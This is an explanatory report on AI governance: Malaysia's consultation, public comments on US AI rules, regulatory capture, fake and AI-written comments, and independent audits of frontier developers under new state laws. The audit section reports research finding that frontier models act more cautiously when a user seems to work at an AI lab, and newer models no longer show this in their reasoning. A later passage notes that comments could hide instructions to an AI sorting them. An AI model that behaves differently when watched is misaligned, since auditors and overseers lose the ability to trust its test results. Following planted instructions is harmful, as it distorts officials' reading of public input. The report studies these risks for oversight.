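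Malaysia's consultation paper on its AI Governance Bill proposed a central AI authority that would work with existing regulators, a set of national principles, and duties that increase with risk, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026). The firm published its summary on 29 July, which left clients who relied on it two days to respond. AmCham Malaysia's *Public Consultation Paper issued for Proposed Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Bill* (2026) also lists an incident reporting system and a "sandbox" where companies can try out products under supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office opened consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026) records that the proposals include testing requirements.

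How the bill would treat a general-purpose model is less clear. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would cover the whole life of an AI system, defined as the working product through which people use AI. That would include a chatbot, but it might not include a trained model that nobody has yet built into a product, even though some of the most useful testing happens at that stage.

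In October Gobind said that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, and that the bill should reach parliament early in 2027 (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)). In November the minister told parliament that the government would use incident reports to spot patterns of risk and improve safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) also reported plans for compulsory responses to certain dangers, such as children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, and for an AI safety institute to develop tests and standards. The testing requirement will have little effect until those tests and standards are ready.

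### Consulting before or after the decision to regulate

China and Malaysia had decided on binding rules before they asked for comments. China allowed a month for responses and Malaysia allowed three weeks. Britain and Australia had not decided whether to legislate when they began consulting in 2023. Britain allowed twelve weeks and Australia about nine. China finalised its rules within three months of publishing the draft. More than three years after their first consultations, neither Britain nor Australia has passed a law on general-purpose models.

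The delay probably came from indecision rather than early consultation. Governments tend to ask open questions when they are undecided, and undecided governments are slow to legislate anyway. Even after a government decides, it can change its mind, as Australia's did after its second consultation. By September 2024 ministers had publicly chosen mandatory guardrails and were mostly asking how to write them, but the same government abandoned the idea 15 months later. When the EU consulted on its code of practice, its rules were already law, so it could not have dropped them as easily.

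The timing also affected what respondents could hope to achieve. A Chinese company responding in April 2023 had a fair chance of getting an impossible guarantee about its training data reduced to a duty to try, but almost no chance of persuading the CAC not to regulate chatbots. People who answered the British white paper could still argue that developers of the most capable models needed binding rules. The government accepted that principle within a year, but the bill has still not appeared.

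## Who responds, and do the responses change the rules?

In US consultations on AI, private individuals usually send most of the responses, while organisations write most of the long, detailed ones. Agencies seem to give the detailed responses more weight, although they often discuss a comment carefully and then leave the rule unchanged.

### Who answered in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared Australia's 2023 discussion paper with two consultations from early 2024, one by NTIA on open-weight models and one in Colombia on a national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. They asked how and when each government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who answered, and whether it showed that it had used the answers.

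Australia received 510 responses, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Australia kept some responses confidential, so the breakdown covers only the 447 it published.

| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities, think tanks and research bodies | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Non-profits and charities | 65 | 17 | 3 |
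| Trade associations | 30 | 9 | Not counted separately |
| Government bodies and officials | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Only one respondent in Colombia was counted as an individual, probably because the form sorted people by the sector they worked in. A professor writing in a private capacity would have counted as academia. Still, more than half the responses came from academics, so the ministry heard mainly from specialists.

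Aaronson and Moreno fault all three governments because far less than one per cent of the population responded. That is a harsh test. A speaker at the *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, held by ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said the median US rule receives about 12 comments and the most common number is zero. By that standard, 326 is a lot. Even a very large response would not be representative, because people choose whether to write.

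The complaint about outreach is stronger. NTIA's head announced the inquiry in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency then published nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Australia tried harder, with eleven roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. Its consultation overlapped with the report of an official inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients, which may have made Australians more willing to respond.

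Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft roadmap. The ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not link to it in the announcement, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. The consultation closed on 6 February 2024, and the final roadmap came out on 12 February. It credited citizens with having "improved" the text, but it kept the draft's structure and content and did not point out any changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this, the ministry said its technical staff had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. A small team could do that with 73 responses in six days, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it did.

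The Australian government gave the best account of what it had done. Its interim response matched public concerns to planned measures, such as a temporary expert group on guardrails, and took up suggestions from particular submissions. NTIA acknowledged the comments in its report on open-weight models but, according to Aaronson and Moreno, did not show how the comments had affected the report.

Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless judge that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was "responsive". This criticism seems unfair to Australia, which explained its reasoning and then proposed binding rules, though it later dropped them. It fits the other two better. People who get no explanation cannot tell whether officials rejected their argument or never read it, and they have little reason to write again. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that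 only 32 per cent of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### What evidence do commenters supply?

Companies know more about their own models than anyone else does, so one might expect them to flood regulators with technical material. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases where a company gains control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what it submits. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in US comments on AI by counting the sources that different kinds of commenter cited.

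The researchers searched the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets had 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work had found that short comments rarely contain much substance. After they also removed unreadable files, supplementary attachments and copies of campaign letters, 2,664 comments remained. One of their statistical models includes only 26 dockets, so the other 14 presumably had no comments left.

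The length rule removed most of the individuals and left companies as the largest group. Individuals had written 8,327 of the discarded comments, more than three times the number in the final sample. The rule makes sense in a study of citations, since short comments rarely contain any. But as a result, the findings describe people and organisations with the time to write at length, rather than the public as a whole.

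The team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the citations, with separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About four-fifths of the passages the model extracted matched the human annotations, and it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the passages the humans had marked. This is accurate enough for comparing groups, provided the model didn't make more mistakes with one group's comments than another's.

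The researchers used simple rules to sort most of the 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. Claude Opus 5 searched for many of the rest, and the researchers kept only its confident answers. Of the 623 they checked, 620 were right. Identifying what kind of organisation had written a comment was harder. The tool they built for this was correct in 84 of 100 test cases, although they again kept only its more confident answers.

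### A company cites four sources, a university more than nine

Long comments naturally cite more, so Tran and colleagues used a regression to compare groups at equal length. Its result amounts to a short formula:

expected citations ≈ 4 × group multiplier × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

For comments of the same length, individuals are expected to cite 0.62 times as many sources as companies, trade associations 1.67 times, government bodies 2.15 times, civil society organisations 2.32 times and universities 2.40 times. A company that writes a comment of typical length cites about four sources, while a civil society group or university that writes the same number of words cites more than nine. Doubling the length multiplies the expected citations by about 2.4, so the company would have to write about twice as much to match that.

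The groups differed most in how much research they cited. In submissions of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did, and civil society groups cited more than three times as many. Companies cited mostly websites, with roughly one research article for every six websites.

Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment was written, made up 42 per cent of all citations to research. The raw share ranged from 26 per cent for trade associations to 51 per cent for civil society groups, but the differences were not significant after the researchers allowed for comment length and the habits of particular organisations. About 44 per cent of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. Citing research before it has been peer reviewed is a reasonable trade-off for being up to date, because peer-reviewed AI research often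 describes models that developers have already replaced.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them produced about 55 per cent of all the self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Companies did not stand out, though Tran and colleagues had expected them to, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 per cent for universities. Universities' own papers made up 40 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 16 per cent for companies, so the figures do not support Tran and colleagues' statement that businesses most often refer to their own research.

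Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion seems fair, but companies may leave the heavily sourced arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of companies and government sources at more than twice the rate. A company's most valuable information may also be unpublished. An engineer's account of how a safety test failed could teach an agency more than a page of footnotes, but the study would count it as zero evidence.

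Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the choices open to policymakers. Their data do not establish this, because a campaign group can cite many kinds of sources in support of a single policy, and the study did not record which policies the comments favoured. It also did not measure whether the citations affected regulators.

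### Do comments change US rules?

Most research on whether responses change the rules concerns other subjects, such as pollution and finance, and its results conflict. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence, according to Tran and colleagues. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) describes a 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, which found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Other work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content.

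In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love used a stricter test, separating comments that an agency merely cited from those that came with a change in the binding text. About two-thirds of the cited comments came with no such change. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups.

The risk of a lawsuit helps to explain this, because an agency has good reason to answer the companies most likely to sue, whether or not it agrees with them. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court also called responding to comments a procedural duty in its own right (Levin 2025). In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe research on organised interests that submitted enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record".

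Citations are a poor measure of influence. Goodman's 2024 report for NTIA cited comments throughout, which is evidence that NTIA read them, but not that they changed its position. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026), a study of comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that the commission responded more to high-quality comments than to comments from powerful members. The study measured responsiveness by citations, so the same caution applies.

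Agencies' responses also depend on the kind of change a commenter wants. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. They agreed more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a different policy. They wrote their most detailed replies to challenges to a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy as a result. A company that wants the definition of "frontier model" clarified has a much better chance than one that wants the rule withdrawn.

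Fan and Yao used AI tools to match 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rules to the individual obligations that the comments discussed, such as deadlines or reporting duties. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with about 52 per cent of the rest. This difference might reflect the comments' influence, or it might only mean that contentious rules attract more comments and more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the effect was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Opposition also made no clear difference. The agency revised 62 per cent of obligations that somebody had opposed and 68 per cent of those that somebody had supported.

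Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, so agencies evidently change their drafts a great deal on their own initiative. Leahey, in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment*, reports that only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. This is a good reason for caution in crediting commenters when a final text differs from a draft, as the FRONTIER Act did from its discussion draft, because some of the differences would probably have appeared without any comments.

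Groups with few resources tend to do badly. Across 182 rulemakings, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that tribal governments and local groups campaigning against pollution were among those least likely to get what they asked for. Forming alliances seems to help. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules more often for coalitions of varied organisations. A small AI safety group might therefore do better writing jointly with a trade union and a consumer organisation than writing alone.

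All of this concerns binding rules, which have a proposed text to compare with the final one. Influence is even harder to detect in a request for information, which has no proposed text.

### The argument about regulatory capture

Critics of AI policy often allege regulatory capture, but they use the term for opposite complaints. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define it as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good rules that companies persuaded an agency to adopt and bad rules that officials devised without industry influence.

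In the classic version of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. A costly licence for training large models could have that effect, which is why start-ups objected to the idea in 2023. In the other version, companies use their influence to get weak rules or none. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most were more worried about weak rules than about rules that keep competitors out, and most did not think US policy had already been captured.

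The reasons for expecting capture are fairly strong. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues, a few companies have more money and far more at stake in a given rule than any member of the public, so they put more effort into influencing it. AI also changes quickly, a handful of companies dominate it, and regulators depend on those companies for technical knowledge. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of US lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them.

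Companies can also affect the research that other people cite. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time worked for or received money from a big technology company. These ties complicate the findings of Tran and colleagues, who counted a paper cited in a university's comment as evidence from the university, whoever had funded the work. Casper and colleagues also warn that demands for more evidence can be used to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco.

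Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, go furthest and call the situation an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political donations and the hiring of former officials, and count 249 instances in 100 news articles. One example is Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. But they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their largest categories include how companies frame the debate, such as by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. A company may make this claim out of self-interest and still be right, and it may make the claim without getting the policy it wants. The count is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but much weaker evidence that they succeed.

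Sceptics make two main points. The first, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. This is less convincing for AI, since OpenAI and Microsoft both supported licensing in their comments to NTIA. The second, stronger point is that a central AI regulator would attract many other interest groups, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. Any of these groups might capture the regulator, but their presence would also make it harder for AI developers to capture it, because officials would hear from well-organised opponents.

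Examples cannot easily settle whether AI policy has been captured. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching a group's wishes does not prove capture, because officials may have wanted the same thing. That uncertainty applies to the 2025 AI Action Plan. In Brussels, model developers had better access, but the code of practice kept outside evaluation. On the present evidence, capture is a serious risk, but nobody has shown that it has happened throughout AI policy.

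Any influence on the rules may occur outside the public docket. The White House reviews important US rules before agencies issue them, and outside groups can ask for meetings. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that had gone through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. In an earlier study described in the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, 65 per cent of the people at these meetings represented regulated industries and 12 per cent public interest groups. The centre favours stronger regulation, but its finding is consistent with Haeder and Yackee's.

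The law also lets agencies skip public comment when they have good cause, for example in an emergency. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six science agencies in the first six months of President Trump's second term, of which 182 had skipped the comment period. Minovi, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, believes many of these 182 rules evaded the law.

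### Mass and fake comments

Most of the comments that US agencies receive are part of campaigns. *Public Pressure*, a study of who organises these campaigns, found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80 per cent of public comments, and that most of these organisations worked in the same public interest coalitions. Supporters typically sign a prepared letter, sometimes adding a personal line or two. Tran and colleagues reproduce two such letters from an AI docket, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small business owner. Both use nearly identical paragraphs to object to AI companies training on their work.

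A mass-campaign letter is honest, because the signatories are real and agree with it, but it adds little information. Research that Tran and colleagues cite found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. They may work better indirectly, by showing members of Congress that voters care.

Fake comments are a different problem. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) takes as its main example the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The proposal drew about 22 million comments, a record. After an investigation, New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

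Both sides had produced fake comments. A campaign funded by broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, had hired marketing firms to collect supporters' signatures. Many of these firms instead used real people's names and addresses without their consent, producing about 8.5 million fake comments. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies themselves had known about the fraud.

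The commission repealed the rule that December. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, had already said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. But they made it impossible to use the docket as a rough guide to public opinion, and real people found their names attached to views they did not hold.

### Comments written by AI

The software the student used in 2017 was crude by current standards, and investigators could find many of that year's fakes by looking for repeated text. Language models remove this weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received. Weiss then told officials and withdrew them. When Weiss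 asked people to tell the fake comments from real ones, they did no better than chance.

Current models are much better, which makes the usual filters less effective. Tran and colleagues treated two comments as duplicates if their text was at least 90 per cent similar. That works well for copied letters, but a campaigner could ask a chatbot for ten thousand versions with different wording, life stories and examples, and none would be flagged as duplicates. The two-page minimum would not help either, since a chatbot can easily write long comments. Even footnotes are no longer much evidence of effort, and an agency would have to check that the sources exist.

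Banning AI-written comments would be a mistake, and probably impossible to enforce. A shop owner with real experience of a faulty AI tool may need help to turn that experience into a useful comment, and Aaronson and Moreno suggest chatbots as a way for people to understand technical consultations. A real person should still stand behind each comment. An agency could check this by confirming email addresses or identities, though that would discourage people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees of an AI company. For technical consultations, it could ignore the number of comments and judge each argument on its merits, since a correct explanation of why a safety test does not work is useful even if it is anonymous or written by AI.

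### Letting AI read the responses

Governments have also started to use AI to sort consultation responses. The British government has built Consult, part of a set of tools named Humphrey, to group free-text responses by theme. Scottish officials tried it in 2025 on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures and checked its results against their own. In the United States, the campaign group Public Citizen has published *Don’t Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a guide to current uses of AI in rulemaking and to pending bills on the subject.

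Sorting comments by machine has obvious appeal for a docket as large as the one for the AI Action Plan. NTIA had every comment read in 2023, but few agencies could do that for a million comments. Machine sorting may also be fairer than the likely alternative, in which tired officials read the submissions from organisations they recognise and skim the rest.

Fan and Yao tested their own tools against human readers who had not seen the machine's answers, and the results varied by task. The language model's answers closely matched the readers' on which obligation a comment addressed, and somewhat less closely on whether the comment supported or opposed it. A simpler program, which compared the wording of draft and final obligations, failed to distinguish editorial changes from substantive ones, because an edit as small as replacing "may" with "must" can turn an option into a requirement.

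Grouping comments by theme helps officials find out what most people are worried about, but it can miss the one comment in ten thousand that identifies a fatal error in the rule, because that comment may not fit any theme. An agency that overlooks it could lose in court. A respondent might also hide instructions to the AI in a document. Officials could guard against both problems by having the software flag unusual arguments for a person to read, checking a random sample of its work by hand, and publishing the themes alongside the original comments so that respondents can see how theirs were grouped.

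## What would an independent audit of a large model involve?

Outside audits of AI developers were suggested in NTIA's docket, and one US state has since made them a legal requirement. The Illinois law, passed in July 2026, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which is easier than judging whether its models are safe but gives less reassurance.

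### Three jobs called "audit"

People use the word "audit" for three jobs that need different skills. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what a company did with what it promised or what a law requires. If the company committed in its safety plan to test before each release whether the model helps with biological weapons, the auditor looks for the results and checks the dates. In a model evaluation, outsiders test the model themselves, for example by trying to get it to help with such weapons. In a governance review, outsiders examine how the company makes decisions, such as who can delay a release and whether staff can safely raise concerns.

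A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might follow a weak plan fully, or have excellent committees but a model whose safeguards fail at the first attempt to bypass them. A claim that a company "passed its audit" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the auditor assessed.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a compliance audit with some governance review. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority, but does not have to test a model. The developer's safety plan must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no minimum, so a developer could apparently write that it seldom uses them. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring outside tests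 of the model.

NTIA worried that an audit with too narrow a scope would give false assurance. New York City's law on hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. In its safety plan, which the Illinois Act calls a frontier AI framework, the company promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, add safeguards if the model scores above a set level, and require its head of safety to approve the release. In 2028 the company has to hire an auditor.

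An auditor needs criteria to judge the company against, and most of the detail in them comes from a framework that the company writes. The Act requires the company to publish this framework on ten topics, follow it, review it yearly and publish a report with each new model. An auditor can check whether the company ran a named test on the final version of the model, but has almost nothing to check if the company promised only to "test thoroughly". The company can also change its promises, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Once it has dropped an inconvenient test, the auditor can't fault it for skipping that test.

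The company then appoints the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company can still talk to several firms and choose the least demanding.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are sensible for files that would be useful to a thief, but an auditor without notes will struggle to compare a test log from March with an email from June. The audit provisions also designate no one to settle disputes over which materials are necessary.

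To review the company's testing, the auditor would collect the test records for every model released that year, repeat a sample of the tests and interview the people who ran them. The auditor could also usefully check whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier version. The Act gives the auditor access to "materials" but doesn't expressly mention staff or the model, so the auditor may have to negotiate for access to both.

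An auditor might find that the company tested an early version of the model and then trained it for another month. The company might reply that the extra training changed little. Under the Act, the auditor must decide whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them. Because these terms leave room for judgement, the auditor could report the late training as a material deviation or leave it out as a technicality. The auditor could also feel pressure to leave it out, because the company will choose next year's auditor.

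The report must also explain the method, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Illinois does not require the auditor to list matters within the scope that nobody assessed, or any material gaps in evidence or access. California has since required this for its own audits, under a law described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Without such a list, readers may not be able to tell whether the auditor found no problem or could not look for one.

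Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company can write the summary itself, so the summary may be flattering, but readers can compare it with the redacted report.

The remedy is the weakest step. The Act does not require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor cannot stop a release. The model may have been on sale for months before anyone reads the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek it. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than five hours. It might worry more about bad publicity or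 a lawsuit that uses the report as evidence.

### What different kinds of access allow an auditor to conclude

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, like any customer | Send prompts and read the answers | Whether the model did something harmful in these tests |
| Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Separate the model's abilities from the safeguards around them | Roughly how dangerous the model would be if a user got past the safeguards |
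| Model internals | Train the model further and study its internal signals | Whether the model has abilities that prompts alone did not reveal |
| Records | Read internal tests, transcripts of attempted attacks and incident reports | Whether the company did what it promised, as far as it wrote things down |
| Staff | Ask who decided what, and why | Whether the records are complete and people followed the plan |

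The kinds of access an auditor might get can only partly be ranked from least to most, because the model and the company's records provide different information. An auditor could test a full copy of the model for months and still not know whether the company had kept its promises without seeing its records. But if the auditor had only the records, they would have to trust the company's test results.

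Tests are also much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. One successful attempt to get weapons advice settles the matter, but a thousand failed attempts do not. If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent tests, it passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*, which gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests passed

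If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A service that handles ten million similar requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times daily. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is not the case when an attacker tries unusual prompts.

An audit also assumes that the model behaves the same way for an auditor as for anyone else. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that this is not quite true, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). The researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but the models answered more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, when the user appeared to work at an AI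 lab.

Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer models no longer visibly do this, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. An effect that is small on average probably leaves most test results informative. But auditors of frontier models are mainly looking for rare and serious failures, and they can learn little about those from an average.

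Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of ordinary use would not help anticipate new problems. Both seem right, and an auditor could use real conversations, with private details removed, to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests, and use the tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred.

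Chiodo also thought access to staff mattered more than access to data, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them would be no better off than an auditor with no documents. This is a good argument against relying on the word "materials" in the Illinois Act.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Part of their job would be to check that a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, which is hard to confirm from outside because outsiders cannot see what a company is training.

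The danger is that the evaluators would come to identify with the company. Chiodo imagined them going for drinks with the staff on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the company pay them would reduce this risk, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. The extra access still seems worth having, because a company can easily mislead even a detached auditor if it chooses everything the auditor sees.

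### The state laws of 2026

| Law | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an auditor every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency must write criteria for designating expert auditors | By January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law must register | From 2029 |
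| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission must study whether to create a framework for outside verifiers | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

Only Illinois requires a developer to be audited. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted that this went significantly beyond the earlier laws in California and New York. A company that later becomes large enough to be covered has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. If future federal rules require equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, state officials can let companies comply with those instead.

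California has the more detailed rules about auditors. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which applicants qualify as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an organisation, for instance over misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The law expressly does not require any developer to use a verification organisation.

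CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version of the bill in which private bodies would have certified models. If someone later sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant could show otherwise. This would have given companies strong reason both to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

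As late as July 2026, the bill would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one set would have covered compliance with state law and another would have covered safety well beyond what that law requires. The final law drops the commission and instead requires the agency to identify existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers will therefore help choose the criteria for their own auditors. Their knowledge is useful, but the agency has good reason to check their advice with people who have nothing to gain.

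AB 1405 bars unregistered people from offering or conducting an AI audit only if the audit covers the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests a model's hacking skills for a developer's own information would probably not have to register. Descriptions of the ban often omit this limit, including the one in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

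Registration also involves much less than licensing. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, and descriptions of its services and methods, and pays a fee. There is no examination, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which would be hard on a small firm, though the agency may charge less.

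The rules of conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not check their own work, so a firm that designed a company's safety controls cannot audit them. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. A firm may not assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but CalMatters' final text only forbids them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

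These rules may not apply to the audits that Illinois requires. Registered auditors must list the California laws they work under, which suggests that "state law" in AB 1405 means California law. California has fairly good rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois does, but its law has only a few sentences about auditors. A federal law, or a third state, could usefully combine California's rules with Illinois's requirement.

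Virginia's law does the least, because it orders only a study. As introduced, the bill would have let verifiers apply for a licence from a state technology agency, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill as a "mandatory" regime with no clear evidence that it would make anyone safer. Under the version the governor approved in April, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), the commission has to consider licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

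### If nobody can measure safety, what is there to audit?

In 2023, NTIA heard the objection that nobody has agreed on standards for auditing AI, and critics still raise it. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a strong version of it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which examines a plan for federal rules that OpenAI published in June. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and weapons lack agreed methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure.

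A compliance audit does not need a measure of safety, because an auditor can establish that a company skipped a promised test without knowing how good the test was. However, a company with a weak plan can still pass such an audit, and the company with the strictest plan could fail because it promised a lot.

Another reply is that some findings are useful without an agreed scale. If an evaluator gets a model to break into a test network unaided, the developer has learned something important. The lack of standards matters much more when the evaluator finds nothing, because nobody can say how hard the evaluator should have tried.

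So the objection rules out certifying that a model is safe, but audits can still report particular facts and their limits. Legislators could also ask a reviewer to judge whether a safety plan is good enough, as the FRONTIER Act would for the very largest developers. That question is more valuable, but the answer will depend heavily on who the reviewer is until better measures exist.

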